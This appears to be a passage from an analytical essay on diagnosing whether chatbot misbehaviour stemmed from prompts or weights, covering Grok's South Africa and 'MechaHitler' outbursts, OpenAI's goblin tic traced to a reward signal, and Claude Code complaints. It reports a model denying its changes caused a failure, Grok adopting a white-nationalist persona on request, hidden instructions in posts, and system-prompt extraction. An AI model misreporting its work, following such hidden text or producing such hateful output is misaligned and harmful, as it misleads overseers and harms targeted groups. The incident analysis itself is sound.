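Before xAI issued its statement, 404 Media asked two computer scientists what might have happened. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta suspected that someone had put text about South Africa in front of every question. He argued that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt but mentioned fine-tuning as an alternative. If xAI had trained Grok too heavily on new example answers, the model could have overfitted, meaning it applied the new pattern where it didn't belong.

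The sudden start is little evidence of the cause, because outsiders don't see training and a company that swaps in new weights can change an assistant's behaviour overnight. The quick end is slightly better evidence of a prompt change. The Atlantic reported that Grok had stopped by the afternoon of 14 May, within about half a day of the edit. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had needed about a day to restore GPT-4o's old weights, although a company that keeps the old version running could switch back faster.

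The most informative sign is that one subject intruded on everything. An instruction about South Africa in the system prompt is still there when somebody asks about baseball, so it can affect that answer as well. But this symptom has other possible causes. Besides over-fitting, Riedl mentioned a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic found the internal activity that represents the Golden Gate Bridge in its Claude model and amplified it. When asked how to spend $10, Claude recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, although nobody had edited the prompt to produce this. Such an intervention takes far more work than editing a prompt, and Riedl thought nobody would do it by accident.

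The Atlantic also considered whether Grok had picked up the subject from posts on X, since the United States had admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees that week. That explanation fits the pig video poorly, because neither the video nor its accompanying text mentioned South Africa.

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such signs:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

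The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one cause than under the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a prompt edit is 10 times as likely as a weight update to make one subject intrude everywhere, and 3 times as likely to produce a fault that ends within hours. Even odds would then become 30 to 1 in favour of the prompt, but multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the signs are independent once the cause is known. Anyone who thinks over-fitting is common would use a much lower figure than 10.

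The prompt theory was correct for Grok, but The Atlantic supported it with a mistaken diagnosis of an earlier case. The magazine wrote that ChatGPT's flattery in April seemed to have come partly from subtle wording in the system prompt, although OpenAI had attributed the flattery to training almost two weeks before the article.

Grok's own explanations contradicted one another. According to Futurism's *Smoking Gun?*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce a supposedly verbatim prompt that included an instruction to accept the narrative of white genocide "as real". In a later reply, reproduced in The Present Age (2025), Grok denied that xAI had given any such instruction and blamed an "over-weighted subset of training data". The supposed prompt fits xAI's statement better than the training-data explanation does. But Futurism noted that Grok was also citing users' posts and news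 reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it, so it may have been repeating the public's theory. Grok's answers alone therefore gave no good way to tell whether the prompt or the training was responsible.

The May outburst is still the clearest prompt-level case among these incidents. Guzdial and Riedl attributed it to the prompt before xAI confirmed this, and the confirmation is credible because it embarrassed the company. An answer of 15 May, in which Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, is not fully explained. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that it was a side effect of the edit, which had reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. But the South African replies had apparently stopped the day before. If xAI had already restored the whole prompt by then, the Holocaust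 answer needs another explanation.

### The edit of February 2025

xAI had blamed an employee's prompt edit once before. In February 2025, a user called Wyatt Walls got Grok 3 to reveal an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a recent hire from OpenAI, who hadn't asked for confirmation before making the change. In this case outsiders had both the behaviour and an instruction that plainly asked for it, and the company confirmed the edit.

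Grok's behavior after xAI removed the instruction is harder to explain. The Decoder reports that its answers to the same questions remained softer. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, even though xAI maintained that the prompt hadn't changed. If the February line had been the only cause, deleting it should have brought the old answers back. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or adjustments to the probabilities of particular outputs. Changes in Grok's search results could also have contributed, since the February episode had produced a lot of new coverage. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for more transparency about such controls.

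### xAI's account of July

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly and that users should notice a difference. Over the following days, xAI also edited Grok's public prompt. It added instructions that included assuming that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

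By 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a thread in which Grok singled out a supposed activist's Jewish-sounding surname and recommended Hitler as the person to deal with such people. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), states that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour. This repetition is better evidence of a real change in Grok's behavior than a few screenshots, although nobody outside xAI knows how many replies Grok posted in that hour.

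xAI published its explanation on 12 July. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, engineers had updated a code path upstream of the bot, meaning software that prepares the model's input. The update unexpectedly appended a set of deprecated instructions, ones that xAI had meant to retire. It stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 PM the next day. A repost of the full statement, *Groks instructies*, lists the appended text. It told Grok, for instance, that it was "maximally based" (internet slang for unapologetically outspoken) and extremely sceptical.

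The company then ran ablations to find which lines caused the behavior. It named three, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also reprints. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response". The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

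This is more than OpenAI offered in April, when it published no ablation of the "vibe" line. But xAI published only the wording of the lines and its conclusion, not how often Grok gave extremist answers with and without each line or how many threads it tested.

The wording also resembles ChatGPT's "vibe" line, which OpenAI's o3 still had almost unchanged in June, with no comparable outburst. An instruction to match the user's tone is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself to cause one. This doesn't show that xAI was wrong, because the rest of Grok's instructions were much more provocative and its input was full of posts from X.

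### The line that outsiders could see

Most outsiders blamed a different piece of text. NPR's report named the new line in Grok's public prompt about politically incorrect claims, which xAI removed on 8 July. That morning, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, had already linked the same prompt change to complaints that Grok was becoming more partisan. The guess was sensible because the line was new, its content matched the behaviour, and xAI deleted it as soon as the trouble became public.

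xAI soon brought the permission back. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, traced the edits in the company's public repository. They date the removal to 9 July, probably because of time zones, and found a new version of the line on 12 July. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes repaired instructions that still allowed politically incorrect claims, now only with empirical evidence behind them. xAI evidently didn't think this permission was the main problem. The return of the line without another such outburst is only weak evidence that it was harmless, because xAI had changed other instructions by then and had announced a block on hate speech before Grok posts.

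The old and new lines may also have had a combined effect. On the night of 7 July, Grok's input apparently contained both the public line permitting it to be politically incorrect and the retired instructions that had been appended. In its statement, xAI described ablations of the appended text but reported no test with the public line removed.

The public prompt change involved more than one sentence. In *No Grok No*, Mowshowitz (2025) quotes Walls, the user who had found the February instruction, on a much larger edit two days earlier that had removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results. A deleted warning can matter as much as an added sentence that sounds like the bad behaviour, though readers of a prompt diff tend to look for the added sentence. Without that warning, Grok might well have taken more from the threads it was replying to.

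None of this would have led outsiders to the lines xAI eventually blamed. Willison noticed that at least one of them had never appeared in the published prompts. Someone who carefully compared every public version would have found a plausible line to blame but missed the appended instructions.

xAI's account also covers only the 16 hours after 11 PM on 7 July. Mowshowitz treats the partisan answers as an earlier and milder stage, before the praise of Hitler. If some of those answers came before that night, the retired instructions can't explain them, and the public prompt change or the unspecified improvements of 4 July become more likely causes.

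Later accounts sometimes merge the two incidents. Neumann and colleagues write in their introduction that xAI attributed the July behaviour to "unauthorized changes". xAI gave that explanation for the May incident, but blamed its own software update for the July one.

### Musk's remark about the foundation model

Musk gave several explanations within a few days. On 9 July he said Grok had been too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate. He later blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reports that observers saw some antisemitic replies with no clear prompting, so manipulation doesn't account for everything. However, a bot that mirrors a thread can produce such replies without anyone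 trying to steer it toward Hitler. Mowshowitz notes that posts to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the model received.

On 12 July, the day of xAI's statement, Musk posted that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a left-wing Grok and "mechahitler". He wrote, in the text that Maginative (2025) reproduces, that hours of work on the prompt had failed because of "too much garbage" in the foundation model, the broadly trained model on which a company builds its assistant. Musk was therefore blaming the weights and the data behind them, but xAI said in its statement that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model" (also quoted in The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology*).

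Whether the two accounts conflict depends on what xAI meant by "independent". If xAI meant that the 7 July update changed code and left the weights alone, Musk's post is compatible with that, because he was explaining why a prompt couldn't produce the political balance he wanted, not what changed on Monday night. If xAI meant that the weights played no part in the behaviour, the accounts do conflict, and nothing xAI published supports its claim. Removing lines from a prompt while running Grok shows how those lines affect Grok, but it can't show that the choice of model is irrelevant.

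Some evidence supports the narrower claim. xAI said that no other service using a Grok model was affected, and Mowshowitz wrote on 9 July that, by all reports, the private Grok tab was behaving normally. If the private and public versions used the same weights, those weights weren't enough to cause the outburst without the public bot's particular input. Outsiders couldn't confirm that the weights were the same. Read Max's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* reports Walls's speculation that the public account was already running Grok 4 before the model's launch. Walls based this partly on the account having answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as though it were Musk.

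Musk's post also deserves some scepticism, because he gave no examples of the prompts that had failed and then recommended xAI's next foundation model as much better.

### Trigger and disposition

A trigger is a change that sets off a behaviour at a particular time. A disposition is a standing tendency, in the weights, to respond to certain inputs in a certain way. In July the retired instructions could have been the trigger, while Grok's training had given it a disposition that many other models lack. In that case the outburst needed both, and either deleting the instructions or replacing the weights would have stopped it.

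This is an extreme form of the interaction described earlier, because neither the instructions nor the disposition would have had this effect alone. The choice of which to change matters in practice. Removing the instructions is quick, but it leaves the disposition in place, and some other input could trigger it.

xAI's word "deprecated" is a clue that the weights mattered. It implies that the company had used the instructions before, or at least prepared them for use. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a prompt update about two months earlier had already warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, which is close to one of the appended lines. If Grok once ran with most of this text and didn't praise Hitler, something else must have changed in the meantime. New weights are an obvious candidate, but so are the other prompt edits and the posts Grok was answering. xAI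 hasn't published the history that would settle this.

People who work with these models disagreed about how much one line in a prompt can change a model's behavior. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact (2025) that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses. Mowshowitz was very confident that adding the public "politically incorrect" line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything like Grok's behavior. He reported no test of this claim, and he wrote before xAI revealed the retired instructions. His baseline guess was that fine-tuning had caused much of the problem. Read Max likewise suggested that both the prompt and new training data may have contributed.

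A weight update could have given Grok a disposition to toxic output, but Grok may already have had one. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he wasn't surprised by toxic output from models initially trained on unfiltered online text. On that view, most models have some capacity for this behaviour, and later training suppresses it to different degrees. *@GrokSet* (2026), a dataset of Grok's conversations on X, includes an exchange in which a user swore at Grok and it replied in the same profane style while giving an accurate explanation. One example can't show how often this happens, and the profanity could have come from the prompt or the weights.

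The obvious experiment is to give other models the same threads from 8 July, with and without the retired instructions, and count extremist answers over many repetitions. The runs without the instructions are needed because some of those threads might provoke a bad answer anyway.

| Result when the instructions are added | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Grok and the other models all become extremist at similar rates | The instructions are enough with ordinary weights |
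| Only Grok becomes extremist | Grok's weights contributed to the outburst |
| The others become ruder, while only Grok praises Hitler | The instructions explain the tone, and Grok's weights much of the content |
| None of them becomes extremist | The test lacks something that was present on 8 July, such as other prompt text or the same Grok weights |

If only Grok reacted, the test would still not show whether xAI had recently changed Grok's weights. Finding that out would require giving an older version of Grok the same instructions. Anyone with API access can use the published list to do part of this testing, but outsiders lack the complete input from that night and can't be sure which Grok weights were running.

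A CNN correspondent ran a similar test on a small scale, described in Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment*. The correspondent paid for upgraded versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok and asked whether people should be careful around Jews. All three gave straightforward, non-hateful answers. When told to take on an edgy white nationalist tone, only Grok complied, and only after some trying. This suggests that Grok was easier to push into hateful output than its competitors. But each product had its own system prompt and filters, so the difference could lie outside the weights. Following an explicit request for a racist persona is also different from drifting into one while replying to a thread.

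### Grok 4 and the search results

xAI launched Grok 4 the night after the outburst, and users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, with a one-word answer. On his first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user saw it search for its own previously reported views and answer "Palestine".

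Willison first suspected a hidden instruction to consult Musk's views, but he found none. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which told it to seek sources representing all parties, and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of arguments. He guessed that the model had information identifying it as xAI's product and Musk as xAI's owner, so its reasoning often treated Musk's views as relevant when a question asked for its own.

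A search record is stronger evidence than a model's explanation of its own behaviour. Willison could see the query and the posts it returned, so he didn't have to rely on Grok's explanation of its answer. The record shows where some of the input came from, but not how much that input changed the answer. One could test the effect by asking the same question many times with search switched off.

xAI largely confirmed the guess. On 13 July it added a comment to the published prompt stating that relying on its developers' public remarks was not the desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Here the company placed the fault in the weights while using the prompt as a stopgap, much as OpenAI had done in April.

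Two days later xAI described a second problem (quoted in Willison, 2025, *xAI*). Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and based its answers on that. The same weights and prompt would presumably have produced a different answer before 8 July, when the meme didn't yet exist. An assistant that searches the web can therefore start behaving differently without its maker changing anything, and what it finds can include its own past failures. Comparing prompts or weights from before and after such a change wouldn't reveal the cause.

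The trained habit was still necessary, since a model that simply answered that it had no surname would never have found the meme. xAI addressed both parts of the problem with prompt instructions telling Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis" and to avoid searching for information about its own identity or preferences. These edits could reduce the behaviour without removing the tendency behind it. Neumann and colleagues show that the commit adding the line about independent analysis also deleted one that gave Grok a dry sense of humour and permission to be vulgar, so any improvement in the bot's public replies after 15 July can't be credited to the new line alone.

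## The goblins in OpenAI's models, 2025 to 2026

In late April 2026, users found a strange rule in Codex's system prompt for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The prompt is in the public source code of Codex CLI, the terminal version of OpenAI's coding agent. The rule forbade the model to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or any other creature unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Willison (2026) quoted the rule on 28 April, the day it became a meme. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* shows it twice in the same prompt, and Exame's *OpenAI se mobiliza para conter interesse espontâneo do ChatGPT por goblins* (2026) reports four copies in the source code.

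A year earlier, OpenAI had edited ChatGPT's prompt to patch a training fault that made the model flatter users, and many people then blamed the prompt for the flattery. The line in Codex's prompt banning goblins was also a patch, but it was easier to recognise as one because a ban on goblins was unlikely to make the model talk about them.

### What a prohibition suggests

Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces a post by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI. System prompts are usually as short as possible, so Mollick assumed that GPT-5.5 would otherwise mention goblins a lot.

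The more arbitrary a prohibition looks, the more likely it is that somebody wrote it after seeing the behaviour. A company may forbid its model to give instructions for making bombs without ever having seen it do so, because the risk is obvious in advance. It has no such reason to forbid a coding tool to mention pigeons.

Gizmodo considered another explanation, that the creatures were canary words planted to help detect attempts to slip instructions into the model's input, but thought such words would be more random. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but Nick Pash, who works on Codex, denied it. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post about an outside test of the models, suggested that a tester had failed to recognise "gremlin" as old engineering slang for a mysterious fault, but another replied that this didn't account for the pigeons or raccoons.

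Users' logs fitted Mollick's reading better. Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted messages from agents running GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a user's computer. At least one agent had used "goblin" several times in a day, apparently to mean "thingy". Pash replied that "this is indeed one of the reasons". Exame describes another exchange, in which the model wrote that it would rather babysit than leave a "performance gremlin" running alone. An OpenAI engineer apologised and said he thought the company had already fixed this, so OpenAI evidently knew of the habit before the public found the line.

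But a ban is evidence only about the weights, prompt and harness combined. OpenClaw's users choose its persona, and a whimsical one could bring out whimsical language. The Codex prompt also included an instruction for GPT-5.5 to match its tone to its personality. So the habit might have depended partly on other instructions, and the ban doesn't show how much.

Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models, had better evidence on this point. According to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’*, Arena confirmed that GPT-5.5 used creature words more often and said it had "no anti-gremlin system instruction on our side". Because Arena runs many models through one site, it could compare different weights largely without the influence of OpenAI's product prompts. Mint's conclusion that the issue was purely on the side of the new models goes a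 little too far, since the questions people ask on Arena also change over time. Still, Arena's data made it hard to attribute the whole habit to the Codex prompt or OpenClaw.

None of this identified the cause. Wired's *OpenAI Really Wants Codex to Shut Up About Goblins* said it was unclear why the models would discuss goblins or pigeons. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected guesses, and the blogger Scott Alexander's was the closest. He suspected that a few of the people rating answers had liked goblin imagery and that some quirk of training had exaggerated the effect of their approval. Andy Ayrey instead suspected heavy training on code, since engineers often talk about "cursed" behaviour in programs. Both guesses attribute the habit to the models' weights, but they imply different fixes.

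### From a verbal tic to a personality prompt

OpenAI published its explanation, *Where the goblins came from*, on 29 April 2026. It dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

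These figures justified a closer look but didn't identify a cause. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of such habits, defines a tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the conversation needs, and warns that raw frequency can't establish one. For example, a rise in conversations about fantasy games would also raise the count. OpenAI published no starting rate, so readers can't tell whether the 175% increase produced a conspicuous habit or made a very rare word slightly less rare. The company didn't find the numbers alarming at the time.

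The numbers rose again with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the goblins were concentrated among users who had selected Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7 times the average

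All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34 times the average

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as a response from the rest of ChatGPT's traffic. (Some responses may have contained several, so this is a ratio of mentions, not of affected answers.)

A ratio that large first suggested that a prompt was the cause, because choosing Nerdy added text to the model's input. The text told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise", to use language playfully and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that choosing Nerdy also switched the user to different weights. OpenAI wrote that the prompt partially explained the quirkiness. It also argued that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly across its users.

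The 78-fold gap doesn't isolate the prompt's effect, though, because users chose the personality themselves, and people who choose Nerdy may talk more about games and folklore. Giving the model the same questions with and without the prompt would have removed that difference. Users' interests probably don't explain most of the gap, but they could explain some of it.

OpenAI also left gaps when it quoted the Nerdy prompt. The quoted parts contain no instruction to mention creatures, but missing text can matter, as *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) shows in an audit of an AI companion called Lita. Of 184 entries in which Lita described itself, 99.5% opened with one of two stock phrases. The researchers first attributed this to the underlying model's style, but withdrew that claim after finding that the prompt offered both openings as examples. If the missing parts of the Nerdy prompt mentioned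 a goblin, the prompt would explain more of the habit than it does in OpenAI's account.

If removing the Nerdy personality had brought its users down to everyone else's rate, total goblin mentions would have fallen by about 66%, and the remaining third would have continued. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and its chart shows a drop in mentions of goblins and gremlins for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the company attributes to the retirement. This is good evidence that the prompt was contributing, but the remaining mentions and the growth from one model release to the next needed another cause.

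### The reward audit

OpenAI suspected that its training for following personality instructions was amplifying the habit. It used Codex to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, it tended to give higher scores to answers with either word.

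Comparing answers to the same task controls for users' interests. A question about dragons may well make a mention of goblins more likely, but it does so for every answer being compared.

OpenAI didn't say how many datasets it examined or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favouring creatures. If each dataset had been equally likely to go either way, and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would have favoured creatures only about 1.3% of the time. So the result is unlikely to be an accident. But the percentage doesn't measure the strength of the preference, because a tiny bonus in every dataset would give a higher percentage than a huge bonus in half of them.

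It is also unclear whether the signal favoured the creatures themselves or only the playfulness it was meant to reward, since answers with goblins in them are probably more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a dull word in the same answer and scoring it again could test this. OpenAI reports no such test, and its description of the process begins with rewards for playful style, some examples of which happened to contain the tic. The distinction hardly matters for choosing between prompt and training, because either preference would make goblins more frequent. It does matter for the repair, since a signal that rewards playfulness in general could produce a different tic after OpenAI removed this one.

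### How the habit reached answers without the prompt

The audit explained why the model mentioned goblins under the Nerdy prompt. But OpenAI had applied that reward only to answers written under the prompt, and users without the prompt were also seeing goblins. The company therefore tracked goblin mentions during training in samples with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion without it.

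This is close to the crossed comparison described earlier, but it uses successive stages of training instead of the old and new weights. The following figures are invented, except for the 78-fold ratio between the columns, which comes from ChatGPT's traffic.

| Mentions per 10,000 responses (invented) | Without the Nerdy prompt | With the Nerdy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 1 | 78 |
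| Later in training | 3 | 234 |

Training triples the rate in both columns. The increase is 2 mentions without the prompt and 156 with it, so Nerdy users would notice the change long before anyone else. But other responses are 39 times as numerous, and at these rates they still account for a third of all goblin mentions. A proportional rise across all responses would therefore look much like a problem with one personality in complaints and screenshots.

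The same weights produce all of a model's answers, so an adjustment that makes a phrase more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mention goblins. The habit spread widely from some training prompts but hardly at all from others.

OpenAI's comparison pointed to training rather than the prompt, because goblin mentions rose in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. Editing that prompt could not have caused this rise, so something in the weights must have changed. The reward audit provided a plausible reason for the change.

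The claim that the Nerdy reward made goblins spread to ordinary answers is an inference from two parallel trends, and another part of the training could have raised both. The reward audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy signal stood out from the others, but OpenAI doesn't give the other signals' scores. A direct test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and check whether goblins still spread to ordinary answers. OpenAI reports no such run, which would take far more compute than counting words in samples it already had.

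### The loop through the training data

A habit learned from a reward in training can persist after the reward is removed. OpenAI describes a loop in which the model produces rewarded answers containing the tic, some of its answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning (training by imitation), and the model trained on them produces the tic more readily. When staff searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, they found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This accounts for the list of creatures in the Codex prompt.

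Let g be the share of a model's answers that mention goblins, and k the factor by which selection raises that share in the examples for the next model. If the next model copies its examples faithfully:

g(next) = k · g(current)

If each round multiplied the habit by a factor k of 1.5, an invented figure, three rounds would multiply it by about 3.4. Removing the reward might lower k to 1, because selection would no longer favour goblins. The habit would then stop growing but stay at its new level, because the next model would still learn from examples containing it. In this simplified picture, getting rid of the habit requires a k below 1, which filtering the examples can achieve. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data.

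Both steps came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy traffic from the comparison. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and they added the prohibition to the prompt. This part of the account is the hardest to reconcile with a prompt as the cause, because the behaviour increased even though the prompt that users would have blamed was gone. Arena's observation, made outside OpenAI, supports this part of the account.

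The fine-tuning examples are a likely source of the habit in GPT-5.5, but OpenAI doesn't show that they were derived from answers written under the Nerdy prompt. Some may have come from other conversations or from people. OpenAI also doesn't report how GPT-5.5 behaved when trained without them.

The loop doesn't explain how the goblins first appeared. OpenAI allows that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026) went through old chats and found that goblins and gremlins seemed to arrive with GPT-4o, several releases earlier. Ace Linguist had taken them for deliberate humour in the style of Tumblr, where users call themselves goblins, and mentions a reported 2024 deal for OpenAI to train on Tumblr's posts. One person's chats can't reliably show when a habit began, and the Tumblr connection is a guess. But if the goblins did begin with GPT-4o, the Nerdy reward may have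 amplified an existing habit rather than created it. OpenAI doesn't say when it began using that reward.

### Outside tests and the published command

Before OpenAI's explanation appeared, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reported an hour of experiments through the API. The tester ran five models both without a system prompt and with the full Codex prompt, usually asking each question ten times. In one question, the tester asked for a creature beginning with G and told the model to ignore its system prompt. In another, the tester asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". The table gives the number of "goblin" answers out of ten.

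| Model | Creature, no prompt | Creature, Codex prompt | Favourite word, no prompt | Favourite word, Codex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5, the model with the ban, never answered "goblin" and didn't mention goblins in ten short conversations about fantasy and adventure. The tester took this as evidence against a training artefact and leaned slightly towards the explanation that coding personas sometimes bring out a weak state. A commenter on the post later linked to OpenAI's explanation and conceded that Alexander seemed to have been right.

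The method was sensible, but the questions were poorly suited to detecting the habit. OpenAI and its users reported goblins appearing in metaphors in longer answers about other subjects, and a request for a single favourite word doesn't call for a metaphor. The tester also set every model to high reasoning effort, while Exame reports that Arena saw the rise especially when GPT-5.5 ran without its high-thinking mode. Ten answers is also a very small sample, since a model that mentions goblins in 5% of its answers will produce none in ten tries about 60% of the time.

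The results do show that a prompt can strongly change a model's answers without any change to its weights. When the tester asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" ten times out of ten with no system prompt and "good" ten times out of ten with the Codex prompt. But that prompt contains many instructions besides the line about creatures, so the results don't establish that this line caused either the reversal or GPT-5.2's drop from eight goblins to none. GPT-5.4 produced three goblins with the Codex prompt and none without it. This may be chance, or the ban may have suggested the word to the model, which the tester had just told to disobey.

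OpenAI then gave outsiders a way to test the effect of the line. After describing the repair, its post gives a short command that copies GPT-5.5's instructions from the user's computer, deletes every line containing "goblins" and starts Codex with what remains. OpenAI offered this as a joke, for people who wanted to "let the creatures run free". Anyone with Codex can also use it as a prompt ablation, because the weights, the harness and all the other instructions stay the same. Outsiders had no comparable test for ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025.

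A useful test would give both versions the same coding questions, in separate sessions, and count the creatures in the explanations. If the line cut the share of answers with creatures from 5% to 0.5% (invented figures), about 200 answers per version would usually be enough to detect the drop. The tester should also count other whimsical images, because a ban can suppress words without suppressing the style. *Where the Evidence Lives* reports that in the audit of Lita, words banned by the prompt were 9 to 15 times rarer per character where the ban applied, but some of the poetic manner survived and participants noticed it.

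If goblins returned when the line was removed, that would confirm Mollick's inference that the line suppresses a tendency in GPT-5.5. Part of that tendency could still depend on the rest of the Codex prompt, so the tester would also want runs with a plain prompt or none. The tester can't use the command to determine whether the tendency came from the Nerdy reward, the fine-tuning examples or older text, because every run uses weights that all three have already affected.

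### How firm OpenAI's explanation is

OpenAI published better evidence about the cause of the goblins than about the cause of the flattery in April 2025. It compared users with and without a personality setting, answers to the same task with and without words like "goblin", and stages of training with and without the prompt. Each later comparison answered an objection that the previous one had left open. The order of events also fits, since the habit grew in a model that never had the Nerdy personality.

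All the decisive data are internal, though. OpenAI published percentages and charts but not the samples, the number of datasets or the absolute rates, and nobody outside the company can repeat the reward audit. OpenAI's account is more believable because the company admitted that it had unknowingly rewarded the habit and then trained another model before finding out. But admitting to goblins is much less damaging than admitting to flattery, and a story about tracking them down also advertises Codex as a research tool.

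There is strong evidence, some of it from outside OpenAI, that the habit was in the weights. The case that the Nerdy reward was the main amplifier is good, but it rests on OpenAI's own account and on the two parallel trends. It is still unclear where the first goblins came from.

A drop in goblin mentions in later models won't show where the goblins came from. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, and the filter should reduce goblins whether they came from the Nerdy reward, Tumblr or anywhere else. To separate the effects of the two changes, OpenAI would have to train one version with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered.

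## Complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had started ignoring instructions, taking shortcuts and making more mistakes on long tasks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power and had deliberately weakened its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, instead blames three changes to the product around the models: a lower default setting, a caching bug and a new line in the system prompt. Blaming the models was the opposite of the error many people had made a year earlier, when they blamed ChatGPT's prompt for flattery that came mostly from training.

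The complaints concerned code quality, forgetfulness and terseness more than character. The attribution problem is the same, though, because users saw the behaviour change and had to guess which part of the system had caused it. Some of the symptoms also looked like character traits. In one set of logs, Claude asked whether it should continue with unfinished work and insisted that its own changes hadn't caused a failure. Users called this laziness, but a model might behave the same way if it reasoned less before acting.

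### Three changes on different schedules

Claude's models can write out reasoning before they act, and a setting called effort controls how much they write. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, after tests in which medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay. A dialog box announced the change, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

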